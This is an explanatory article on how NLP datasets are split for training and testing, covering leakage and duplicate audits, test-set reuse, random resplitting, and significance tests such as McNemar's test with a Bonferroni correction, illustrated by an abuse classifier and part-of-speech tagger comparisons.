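# Predefined and Diversified Data Splits for Testing Whether Language Models Generalise

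## Data splits and what a test score claims

A data split divides a dataset into parts for building and testing a machine-learning model. The model learns from one part, and developers use another, which the model has not seen, to measure how well it handles new material. Researchers call that ability generalisation, and most published accuracy figures for language models depend on a split of some kind. Datasets usually come with one fixed split, called the predefined, standard or original split. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, have argued for years over whether that one split is enough.

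Suppose the staff of a website want software that flags abusive posts. They collect 10,000 posts, and moderators label each one as abusive or not. Developers train a model on 8,000 of these posts, the training data, from which it learns to connect wording with labels. They use another 1,000, the development data, to choose between versions of the model and adjust its settings. They don't use the last 1,000, the test data, until the model is finished. If it then labels 900 of those correctly, its test accuracy is 90%.

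In practice, developers of neural networks usually check the development data after every pass through the training data and keep the version that scores best, as van der Goot (2021) points out in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*. This inflates development scores, so researchers compare models on the test data instead. In a random sample of papers from a leading NLP conference, half of those from 2010 evaluated fewer than four new models on the test data, but only a quarter of those from 2020 did. A test set that has guided many decisions about models is no longer quite unseen, even if no model was ever trained on it.

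### What the score estimates

The 90% is a fact about 1,000 old posts, and the website cares about posts that nobody has written yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what connects the two. The measured quantity is the empirical error, the average over the n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a post, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The abuse classifier so has an empirical error of 0.10. We want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average of ℓ over the population of posts from which the test posts came.

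A test score can stand in for a model's accuracy on new posts if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on it. The test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of which posts appear, how often, and with which labels. There must also be enough examples, which is the easiest condition to check. With 1,000 posts and 90% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is just under two percentage points.

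The requirement about draws causes most of the problems. Textbooks such as Dive into Deep Learning, in its *Generalization* chapter, call it the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption and state it as a match between training data and test data. Predicting performance in use, though, depends on how well the test data match future data. Shuffling the 10,000 posts before dividing them makes the test posts resemble the training posts, but it doesn't make either set resemble next year's posts.

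Next year's posts will probably differ from this year's. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tracked several large collections of web text and found that document length, grammar and topics all drift over time. Models did steadily worse as the gap between their training text and test text widened. The drop in performance was larger when models predicted later text from earlier text than the reverse, and deployed models always have to predict later text.

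A change of source can lower a score just as much. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs written to make a language model misbehave. On the official test portions of six datasets, one simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.997. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The paper then used a procedure called leave-one-dataset-out, which trains the classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round rose nearly thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 8.8%. The official test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a classifier could score well on them by learning the quirks of each source.

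Some test sets differ from real use even when no system has trained on them. In *90% F1 Score in Relational Triple Extraction*, Saini, Pal and colleagues (2023) examined systems that pull facts out of news text, such as who founded which company. The published tests contained only sentences with at least one such fact, whereas most sentences online may have none. The systems were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported facts that are right with the share of real facts that the system finds. When the experimenters put fact-free sentences back and adapted nine leading systems to cope with them, F1 fell by roughly 10–15% on one dataset and 6–14% on another. The earlier scores were sound estimates of performance on text in which every sentence contains such a fact, but users would not encounter text like that.

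### Where predefined splits come from, and why they last

Dataset builders have often chosen their splits without much care about what the test should measure. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) note in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that predefined splits often follow the order in which texts were published or sampled. Others come from shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers hand out training data and hold back the test data until the end. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace this arrangement to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s after AI researchers had spent years promising much and delivering little. Other splits were set by an early, influential paper. *POS Tagging (State of the art)*, a wiki page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, records that most work since 2002 on tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on has followed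 one paper's division of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Builders of sentence parsers conventionally train on a different set of sections from the same corpus, according to Manning (2011) in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*.

The main reason to keep a predefined split, however it was first chosen, is that it makes results comparable. If two papers report 91% and 92% on the same 1,000 posts, a reader can compare the scores without rerunning anything, but if each paper draws its own test set, the difference may come from the draw. Van der Goot raises this objection to making new splits for every paper. Using a fixed split also takes less computation than retraining on many new ones. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six taggers on twenty fresh splits, and for one of the six this took more computing power than they thought many researchers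 would have. A fixed split also prevents authors from choosing, even unintentionally, a test set that favours their new model.

All three are reasons for using a predefined split to compare models. They offer no grounds for thinking that its score forecasts anything.

### Three questions for one number

People use test scores to answer at least three different questions, which the abuse classifier can illustrate. The website's owner wants to know how well the model will do in use, such as how many abusive posts it will miss next year. A researcher with a new training method wants to know which of two models is better, so which one scores higher matters more than either score. An engineer wants to know which kind of change breaks the model, such as longer posts, new slang or a different forum.

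A split can be a good test of one of these and a poor test of another. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the clearest example, which comes from image recognition. Models keep roughly the same ranking on the small dataset CIFAR-10 as on the much larger ImageNet. The ranking also holds when the models are trained from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. But the models' accuracies change, even between similar datasets. So a fixed test set may be a good guide to which model is better but a poor guide to how well either will do on other data. It is less clear how far this extends to language models, because rankings on benchmarks that combine many tasks are much less stable, according to the same essay.

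Some of the later quarrels over splits come from people answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick asked which of two systems is better, and recommended repeated random splits as a check on published rankings. When Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits are too optimistic, they had changed the target. What counts, for them, is performance on data that users would expect a system to handle, and not just on the corpus that somebody happened to annotate. That is a reasonable thing to want, but random splits could fail at it and still rank systems correctly. (Søgaard and colleagues also report a case in which the ranking itself flipped on new data, so the two questions are not wholly separate.)

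This does not resolve every disagreement. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), a study of software that divides words into meaningful parts in 19 languages, found that random splits gave more reliable estimates of scores on new test samples than deliberately difficult splits did. That contradicts what Søgaard and colleagues found on the same question. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) report that the literature usually recommends choosing a split to suit the purpose of the evaluation, with no single right answer. Søgaard had earlier argued against random splits.

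One alternative to a predefined split is a random split, in which chance alone decides which examples are used for testing. In a biased split, the test data differs from the training data in a way the tester has chosen or computed, for instance by putting the longest tenth of the posts in the test. An adversarial split is a biased split that an algorithm computes to make the two parts as different as possible, or the test as hard as possible. Diversified splits are several splits of the same data, made by different rules and used together, each to test a different kind of generalisation.

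A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of examples a model is trained on and the kinds it is tested on. Test data is in-distribution if it is drawn from the same source and in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. If the classifier scores 90% on an in-distribution test and 78% on posts from another forum, the 12-point difference is its generalisation gap.

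### The GenBench taxonomy

Describing a test set as "another forum" is still vague. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more exact way to describe tests, the GenBench taxonomy, and used it to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. The table applies the taxonomy's five axes to a version of the abuse classifier that starts from a general-purpose language model, which the developers train further on posts from a gaming forum and test on posts from a parenting forum.

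| Axis | Possible values | The abuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: why run the test? | practical, cognitive (does the model generalise as people do?), intrinsic (did it learn the task as intended?), fairness | practical, if the parenting forum plans to use it |
| Type of generalisation | compositional (new combinations of known parts), structural (new grammatical forms), across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness (to accidental patterns in the training data) | across domains |
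| Type of shift | covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple | covariate, with a complication |
| Source of the shift | naturally occurring, natural data split artificially, one part generated, all data generated | naturally occurring |
| Place in the training pipeline | training to test, fine-tuning to test, pretraining to training, pretraining to test, several at once | fine-tuning to test |

The type of shift needs some probability. The chance of meeting a post x with label y factors into two parts, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The first says which posts turn up, and the second says which label a given post should get. Under covariate shift only p(x) changes: parents write about different things, but the same words deserve the same label. Under what Hupkes and colleagues call label shift only p(y|x) changes, and under full shift both do. (Other authors use "label shift" for a change in how common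 each label is, so it pays to check which is meant.)

However, "I'm going to kill you tonight" may be friendly banter on the gaming forum and a threat on the parenting one. Hupkes and colleagues give the similar example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. They still classify a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same. But when the correct label for an identical post changes between forums, a model that sees only the text cannot detect the change, so a low score is weak evidence of how well it learned.

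The motivation axis affects what a test should measure. If the website's operators were concerned about fairness, the right measure would be accuracy on the worst-served group instead of average accuracy on a second forum. Hupkes and colleagues cite earlier work in which toxicity classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" appeared so often in toxic training comments. A few hundred such errors can have little effect on average accuracy over a large test set. Only 3% of the experiments in the review had fairness as their main motive, though the search terms may have missed some.

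The review also found that more than a fifth of the experiments with a practical motivation used artificially split or wholly generated data. Hupkes and colleagues question how much such tests reveal about a model in use. The same doubt applies to a test on the longest posts. It could show the engineer that the model does poorly on long posts without helping the owner estimate next year's error rate, unless next year's posts happen to be long.

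### When the tester does not know the training data

So far the tester has had both the training data and the test data, but with large pretrained models this is often not the case. Such a model has already learned from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the website might instruct it to flag abuse without training it further. All 10,000 labelled posts can then be used for testing. But the training side of the split is now the pretraining data, which the model's developer may never have published.

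Hupkes and colleagues use "assumed shift" for experiments that researchers present as tests of generalisation without checking how the test data relates to the training data. They found that the share of such experiments had risen over the preceding years, and that most of them tested pretrained models directly. Their examples include BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, some designed to measure generalisation. Its creators ran it on models whose training data was not public.

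The test posts may have been in that data, which is called contamination and breaks the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. Even without exact copies, one model may have been trained on far more text resembling the test than another. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. Comparisons between models, the greatest strength of a fixed split, then become doubtful too.

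## Auditing the split that comes with a dataset

A tester who has both parts of a split can check, before training anything, whether the test data is as new to the model as it should be. The usual problem is leakage, where information about test examples reaches the model through the training data. The most obvious case is a post that appears in both parts. A less obvious case is an author whose posts appear in both, because a model can learn that person's writing habits and use them to score better on the test. It makes sense to start with what a computer can find in minutes and finish with the test set's history, which the data doesn't record.

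### Exact duplicates

A few lines of code can find copies by converting every text to lower case, replacing punctuation with spaces, reducing runs of spaces to one, and looking up each test text among the training texts. The first number to record is the share of test texts that also appear in the training set. Repeating the search on the raw text shows how much this share depends on the clean-up.

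Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, ran this check on 1.26 million purchase records from the state governments of California and Washington. The task is to give each record a code from a standard list of goods and services, using only a short description of the item. After a random split, 60.7% of the Californian test records and 61.2% of the Washington ones had a match in the training set. Counting only byte-for-byte copies, the figures were still 54.7% and 60.6%. Government offices buy the same supplies year after year, so a random split puts copies of the same record in both training and test sets.

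The share of duplicates in a test set limits how much they can inflate the score. If a share d of the test items are copies, the total score exceeds the score on the other items by d times the difference between the score on the copies and the score on the others, so never by more than d. Copies that make up 1% of a test set can therefore add at most one percentage point, but if they make up 60%, the total score can be a very poor guide to performance on new items.

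It is worth checking at the same time whether identical texts carry identical labels. In the Californian data, 15,383 different descriptions appeared under more than one code, and they accounted for 47.6% of all records. A classifier that sees only the description can do no better than give each one its most frequent code, which puts a ceiling on accuracy:

ceiling = (1/N) Σₜ max_c n(t, c)

Here N is the number of records and n(t, c) is the number of records that pair text t with code c. The ceiling is 79.4% for California and 98.4% for Washington, where the descriptions are full product titles from Amazon. A score of 78% would therefore be close to the ceiling for California but mediocre for Washington.

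### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

A split can pass the check for copies and still leak badly. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined WebQuestions, TriviaQA and Open Natural Questions, three popular sets of factual questions. None contained an exact duplicate, but the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" closely matched the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall".

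Lewis and colleagues used human annotators to identify test questions that paraphrase training questions, because automatic rules miss some paraphrases and flag false ones. They randomly sampled 1,000 questions from each test set. For each question, a program listed up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer, favouring those that shared the most words with it. Three annotators then marked the true paraphrases. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the sampled questions in each test set had one. Of 100 such questions that they examined more closely, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two.

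The method works only when answers are specific enough to use as search terms, which rules out a label like "abusive". For the abuse classifier, a tester could instead retrieve the training posts most similar to each sampled test post and have a person read them. A few hundred posts would be enough for a rough estimate.

A nearest-neighbour baseline can also give a warning sign without annotators. It finds the training item most similar to the test item and copies that item's answer, so it has almost no ability to generalise. On Open Natural Questions, such a baseline answered 26.7% of the questions correctly, while BART, a neural language model trained on the same data, answered 26.5%. When copying does as well as the trained model, the test mostly measures the ability to look up answers.

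### Scoring seen and novel items separately

Once the tester has marked which test items have a counterpart in training, the most useful step is to score the two groups separately. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 test posts in the abuse example have a copy or close paraphrase in the training data, and the classifier labels 690 of those correctly and 210 of the other 300. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but its accuracy on novel posts is 70%. If 70% of the novel posts are harmless, a program that labelled every post harmless would be just as accurate on them.

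A rival classifier gets 655 of the seen posts and 240 of the novel posts right. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, so it would rank lower, even though it is ten percentage points more accurate on the novel posts.

How much each score matters depends on how often future posts repeat earlier ones. If a share s of them do, the expected accuracy is s × (seen score) + (1 − s) × (novel score). With s at 10%, the first classifier's expected accuracy is about 73%. A website with a lot of copied spam might have a much higher s, and then the seen score should count for more.

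Lewis and colleagues scored question-answering systems this way, with a middle group of new questions whose answers had appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Open Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Question seen | Only answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia first | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
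| T5-11B, a large model answering from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model answering from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART had learned to repeat memorised answers, which could not be seen from its overall score of 26.5%. These systems date from 2020 and their scores are out of date, but anyone who still uses the same splits has the same overlap between training and test data.

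Answers that recur in the data tend to be countries, small numbers and famous people, so the questions in the last column are probably harder regardless of memorisation. A gap between scores on seen and novel items therefore reflects both the benefit of having seen an item before and the difficulty of unusual items.

Gupta repaired the split by grouping records so that all those with the same cleaned-up description went to the same side. Models that use word counts lost between 0.8 and 8.6 points, depending on the model, the dataset and how fine the codes were. These losses were much smaller than the gap between seen and novel descriptions. For example, a naive Bayes classifier, which learns how strongly each word points to each code, scored 56.0% on seen Californian descriptions and 31.9% on novel ones, a gap of 24.1 points. Grouping lowered its overall score by only 5.1 points, from 45.9%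 to 40.8%.

Part of the explanation is that the 45.9% was an average over both kinds of record, so even a fall to the novel score would have been a drop of 14 points, not 24. Gupta adds that grouping removes identical texts but leaves near-duplicates and shared brand names, and that it makes the training data more varied, which helps the model. Near-duplicates can't be the full explanation, because novel records in the random split had the same help. The two tests also contain different items. After a random split, the novel records are mostly items that an office bought once, since at least one copy of any popular item almost certainly landed in training. A grouped test set also includes popular items, with all their copies, and these may be easier to code.

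Grouping lowered the models' scores by such different amounts that the drop could not be used to correct other published scores. At the finest level of the Californian codes, nearest-neighbour search lost 8.6 points, while a fine-tuned neural network lost 3.4. On the Washington data, grouping changed which model scored higher. Nearest-neighbour search scored 87.5% on the random split and the network 87.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On the grouped split, they scored 79.5% and 83.0%. The best argument for a fixed split is that it makes models' scores comparable, but here leakage had made the comparison unreliable.

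Gupta also compared the novel score with real use. In a commercial product from Gupta's own company, the model handled only purchases that nothing in the customer's earlier records could settle. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions for these purchases. The benchmark's figures for novel Californian text were similar, at 31.9% for naive Bayes and 34.8% for a stronger nearest-neighbour method. The match is encouraging, though the 32.4% pools three customers whose acceptance rates spanned about nine percentage points.

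### Items that are new only in part

Some test items combine a familiar part with an unfamiliar one, and a single seen-or-novel label hides which part causes the trouble. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, studied software that produces word forms. Given a dictionary form and a grammatical description, such as "sit" and "past tense", it should return "sat". Suppose the training data contains only "see" with its present participle and "sit" with its past tense. Four kinds of test item are then possible:

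- "see" in the past tense, where both parts are familiar but their combination is new
- "eat" in the past tense, where only the verb is new
- "sit" in its non-finite form, where only the grammatical description is new
- "run" in the third person singular present, where both are new

Across six languages and four systems, accuracy was 48 to 50 points lower when the grammatical description was new, but less than two points lower on average when the dictionary form was new. Random sampling had produced test sets in which 80% of items had familiar descriptions when the training set was small, and 96% when it was larger. The total scores therefore depended heavily on how many items with familiar descriptions the sample happened to include.

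In English, a system can't reasonably be expected to guess an irregular form from a combination of grammatical features it has never seen. In Turkish and Swahili, though, each feature roughly corresponds to its own affix, so a system should often be able to assemble the form for an unfamiliar combination. The gap in those two languages was still between 39 and 52 points.

An earlier study by Goldman and colleagues had found the opposite weakness, in which scores fell sharply on new dictionary forms. Kodner and colleagues could not reproduce this and suggest that the splitting method, the choice of systems or unmeasured overlap in the grammatical descriptions may explain the conflict. An auditor should count overlap in dictionary forms and grammatical descriptions separately, because nobody knows in advance which kind will matter.

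### Shared authors, documents and speakers

Two posts can share no sentences and still come from the same user. An auditor can check for this kind of overlap by listing every field that links items, such as user name, discussion thread, source document or speaker, and counting for each field how many test items belong to a group that also appears in training. If most do, the auditor can split the data again, keeping each group whole on one side, and retrain the model. A large fall in the score suggests that the original score depended on the overlap. Van der Goot makes a related criticism of random splits, which put sentences from one document in both parts and so raise scores unrealistically.

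It is hard to predict how much a shared group helps. When Gupta held out whole suppliers, the naive Bayes score fell from 45.9% to 33.7% on the Californian purchases but only from 78.9% to 77.8% on the Washington ones.

For texts grouped by person, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) recommends keeping all of each person's texts on the same side of the split. Splitting by person is unnecessary if the classifier will never be applied to new people, because it can then legitimately learn the quirks of the existing ones. This exception doesn't apply to the abuse classifier, since new users join the website all the time.

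Splitting by person removes the leakage but leaves a second problem, which concerns the margin of error. If the classifier copes badly with one user's style, it will probably get several of that user's posts wrong, so ten posts from one person carry less information than ten posts from ten people. The design effect measures the loss:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the average number of texts per person. The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in correctness that is between people. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of DEFF.

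In the earlier example of 1,000 test posts and 90% accuracy, with ρ at 0.1, DEFF is 1.9 if 100 users wrote ten posts each, and the margin of error rises from 1.9 points to about 2.6. If 20 users wrote 50 posts each, DEFF is 5.9 and the margin is about 4.5 points, before a further correction for the small number of users. In Anglin's simulations, with up to 50 people and about 30 texts from each, a standard 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. If the budget covers a fixed number of labelled texts, it is better to sample more people than to take more texts from each.

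### How often the test set has been used

Researchers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score will, to some extent, pick the version that suits those particular examples, a problem called adaptive overfitting. An auditor has to reconstruct how the test set has been used from the number of entries on a public leaderboard, the number of papers that report the score, and the team's own log of test runs, whose absence is a bad sign.

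Auditing how a test set has been used is difficult because papers often omit which part of the data a result came from. Van der Goot found this in many of the papers he sampled, especially the later ones. He took 100 random papers each from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics and counted how many new models each one evaluated on the test data. He left out baselines and repeat runs with other random seeds, so the rise between the two years reflects more versions of the papers' own models. He argues that if a test set's scores became unreliable after a fixed number of evaluations, doubling the number of models per paper would halve the number of papers that could use it, though nobody knows what that number is.

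His remedy is a fourth part of the data, the tune split, which researchers use instead of the development data to choose the best pass through the training data. The development data then gives a fair comparison between versions, and researchers can save the test data for the end. To avoid wasting labelled text, they can add the tune split to the training data for the final run.

Van der Goot tested a tune split on nine languages with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The extra split often led to different settings, but none of the differences in final test scores was statistically significant. He concludes that one parser clearly improved, but his results do not support this. A tune split therefore hasn't been shown to produce better models, and the reasons to use one are cleaner development scores and less temptation to consult the test data.

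### How much damage reuse has done

The direct way to measure the damage from reusing a test set is to collect a new one by the original method and run the old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These drops seem at first to be the result of that reuse.

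A fall can have other causes, however. Let L be the error rate, S the old test set and D the population behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. Then:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is the effect of changed data, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most. The other two effects can't be separated for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. If reuse explained the drop in accuracy, later models should be more overfitted to the old test set, and their gains should shrink on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models kept almost the same order. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that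 this doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that inflates every model's old score equally.

Differences between the old and new images turned out to explain most of the ImageNet drop. For each image, Recht and colleagues had measured what share of crowdworkers agreed that it showed the labelled object, and they chose new images to match the old ones on this measure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measurements were noisy, and the new images came from a pool that was less clear overall. As a result, some new images were chosen because their measured agreement was higher than their true agreement. With 40 workers per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias removed 8.1 points of the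 average 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could come from reuse of the test set or from some other difference in the images, and the data cannot separate the two.

For language, the best evidence comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions by the original procedure and tested more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on them. Scores on new Wikipedia passages differed from scores on the original ones by only 1.5 F1 points on average. F1 here measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct answer.

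There is a small wrinkle. An extra point on the old test was worth 0.92 points on the new one, and the top model lost 2.7 points where one of the weaker ones lost 0.7. That is the direction one would expect from reuse. But the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their own average fell by 2.7 points as well. People who had never tuned anything on the old test lost as much as the best model, so slightly harder questions are the likelier explanation. (The 7,938 new questions also came from only 48 articles, so the problem of grouped data applies here, and margins that treat the questions as independent will be too narrow.)

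Changing the source of the passages lowered scores far more. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. An auditor with limited time should therefore check for duplicates, shared groups and the source of the text before worrying about how often a leaderboard's test set has been reused. All three benchmarks had thousands of test items, though, so the auditor shouldn't assume that reuse matters as little for a test set of 200.

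Training on the evaluation data can distort scores much more than using it often to choose between models. SQuAD's development questions and answers were public, and developers had used them heavily for model selection. Scores on them still closely matched scores on the hidden test set, except for three models that had been trained on the development questions.

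## Redrawing the split at random to test a ranking

A split can pass every check in an audit and still favour one system by luck. The 1,000 test posts for the abuse classifier might happen to contain a lot of the slang that one model handles well. To check for this, a tester can shuffle all the data, divide it again, retrain every system and see whether the ranking changes. Krymolowski warned early on, in *Using the Distribution of Performance for Studying Statistical NLP Systems and Corpora*, that results from a single split are subject to sampling noise. Later papers, though, argue over an experiment by Gorman and Bedrick.

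### Six taggers on the predefined split

Gorman and Bedrick chose part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, because data and software were easy to get. They picked nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported to be the most accurate of its day. Three failed to compile or run properly, which left six.

They first tried to replicate the published results on the predefined split, which dates from Collins's 2002 paper on one of the six taggers. It divides the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled corpus, into sections 00–18 for training, 19–21 for development and 22–24 for testing. They also used OntoNotes, in which a single experienced annotator had relabelled much of the same text.

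The published ranking replicated on both corpora. Every difference was statistically significant except the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, on OntoNotes. But the margins were small. On the Penn Treebank, Stanford led LAPOS by 0.13 percentage points, or about 170 of the 129,654 words and punctuation marks in the test.

### McNemar's test and the Bonferroni correction

When two classifiers label the same posts, the posts that both get right or both get wrong can't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the posts on which exactly one of them is right. If the two are equally good, each of these disagreements is like the toss of a fair coin. With n disagreements, of which k favour the first classifier, the one-sided p-value is the probability of at least k heads in n tosses:

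p = Σ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ, summed from j = k to j = n

Suppose two abuse classifiers disagree on 100 of the 1,000 test posts, and the first is right on 60 of them. Its accuracy is two points higher, and p is about 0.028, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If they had disagreed on only 30 posts, with the first right on 25, the lead would still be two points but p would be about 0.00016. To run the test, a reader therefore needs both systems' answers to each item, not just their published accuracies.

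At a threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in twenty between equally good systems will produce a false winner. Over twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for twenty splits gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The 60–40 result fails this stricter test, but a 65–35 result, with a p of about 0.0018, passes.

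*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) recommends methods built on this correction when the tests may depend on one another. The correction remains valid in that case because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Tests on random splits of one dataset need this protection because the splits share most of their examples.

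Gorman and Bedrick used a two-sided McNemar's test, which checks for a lead in either direction. They also applied the "mid-p" adjustment, which subtracts the probability of the exact result observed from the two-sided p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked this version in 9,595 scenarios and never found its false-positive rate above the intended 5%, while the ordinary exact test was needlessly cautious. With the mid-p adjustment, a 65–35 result has a p-value of about 0.0027 and just misses the corrected threshold, so a result must be at least 66–34 to pass.

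### Twenty random splits

Gorman and Bedrick then randomly divided the sentences of each corpus into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They did this twenty times, retraining all six taggers each time. The last two columns of the table give the number of trials in which a tagger was significantly better, after the correction, than the one in the row above.

| Tagger | Accuracy on predefined split, Penn Treebank (%) | Accuracy on predefined split, OntoNotes (%) | Significant wins over tagger above, Penn Treebank | Significant wins over tagger above, OntoNotes |
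|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT | 96.46 | 96.22 | – | – |
| Collins | 97.14 | 96.79 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS | 97.22 | 97.09 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford | 97.35 | 97.14 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J | 97.42 | 97.42 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair | 97.74 | 97.90 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the published ranking held. In seven of the ten comparisons, the higher-ranked tagger won significantly in at least 19 of the 20 trials. The exceptions were Stanford against LAPOS on both corpora, and LAPOS against Collins on OntoNotes.

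The size of a lead on the predefined split was a poor guide to whether it would hold on random splits. On the Penn Treebank, LAPOS led Collins by 0.08 points and won all twenty trials, while Stanford led LAPOS by 0.13 and won one trial. On OntoNotes, LAPOS led Collins by more, 0.30 points, but won only seven trials.

Gorman and Bedrick conclude that a system like Stanford's is "overfit to the standard split" and not a genuine improvement. This seems too strong for the Penn Treebank. The significance threshold was p = 0.05 for the original comparison but 0.0025 for each random trial, so a small but real advantage could easily pass the first and fail the second. Stanford scored below LAPOS in only two of the twenty Penn Treebank trials. On OntoNotes it scored below LAPOS in fourteen trials, but its lead on the predefined split had not been significant there (p = 0.14). The safest reading is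 that the two taggers perform very similarly and that their published ranking is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

### Shuffling sentences or whole documents

Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the predefined one. Gorman and Bedrick suspect this is because they shuffled individual sentences rather than whole documents. In the predefined split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and only once in the test set. Random splitting will probably put sentences from that document in both the training and test sets, so the test set will contain fewer words that are absent from the training data. Audits check for this kind of leakage through shared documents.

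The shuffle may have affected the ranking as well as the scores. On the predefined split, Stanford's clearest advantage over LAPOS was on words absent from the training data, where it tagged 90.6% correctly and LAPOS tagged 88.7%. A shuffle that leaves fewer of these words in the test set gives this advantage less weight. Redrawing the splits by whole article would show how much this matters, and would be a fairer comparison for taggers that will be used on new articles.

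Redrawing by document can lower scores instead. *Event Detection with Neural Networks* (2018) tested models that find mentions of events in text, using ten random divisions of 599 documents. Almost every model scored lower than on the usual split, because the random test sets included weblogs and other informal writing, while the usual test set was entirely newswire. Scores also varied more, with one model's standard deviation rising from 0.86 to 2.60 points, and the confidence intervals of all the models overlapped.

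A ranking can be stable even when the systems' score intervals overlap. Kulick, Ryant and Santorini (2021), in *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English*, were worried by the tagger results because their own corpus had only 232 source texts, and one odd text could distort a test set. They made eight splits, keeping all the files of a text on the same side and balancing the historical periods. Two versions of their parser averaged 90.5 and 89.9 F1 on the test data, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8. The first version scored higher on all eight splits, because a hard test set was hard for both, and the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. Testers should therefore run all systems on the same redrawn splits and compare the scores split by split.

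### When is a difference too small to matter?

When a significance test finds no difference between two systems, that doesn't show they are equally good. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, reran the tagger comparison with a method that can estimate the probability that two taggers are equivalent. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, and repeated it twenty times with a new random division each time. This gave 200 scores per tagger on each corpus.

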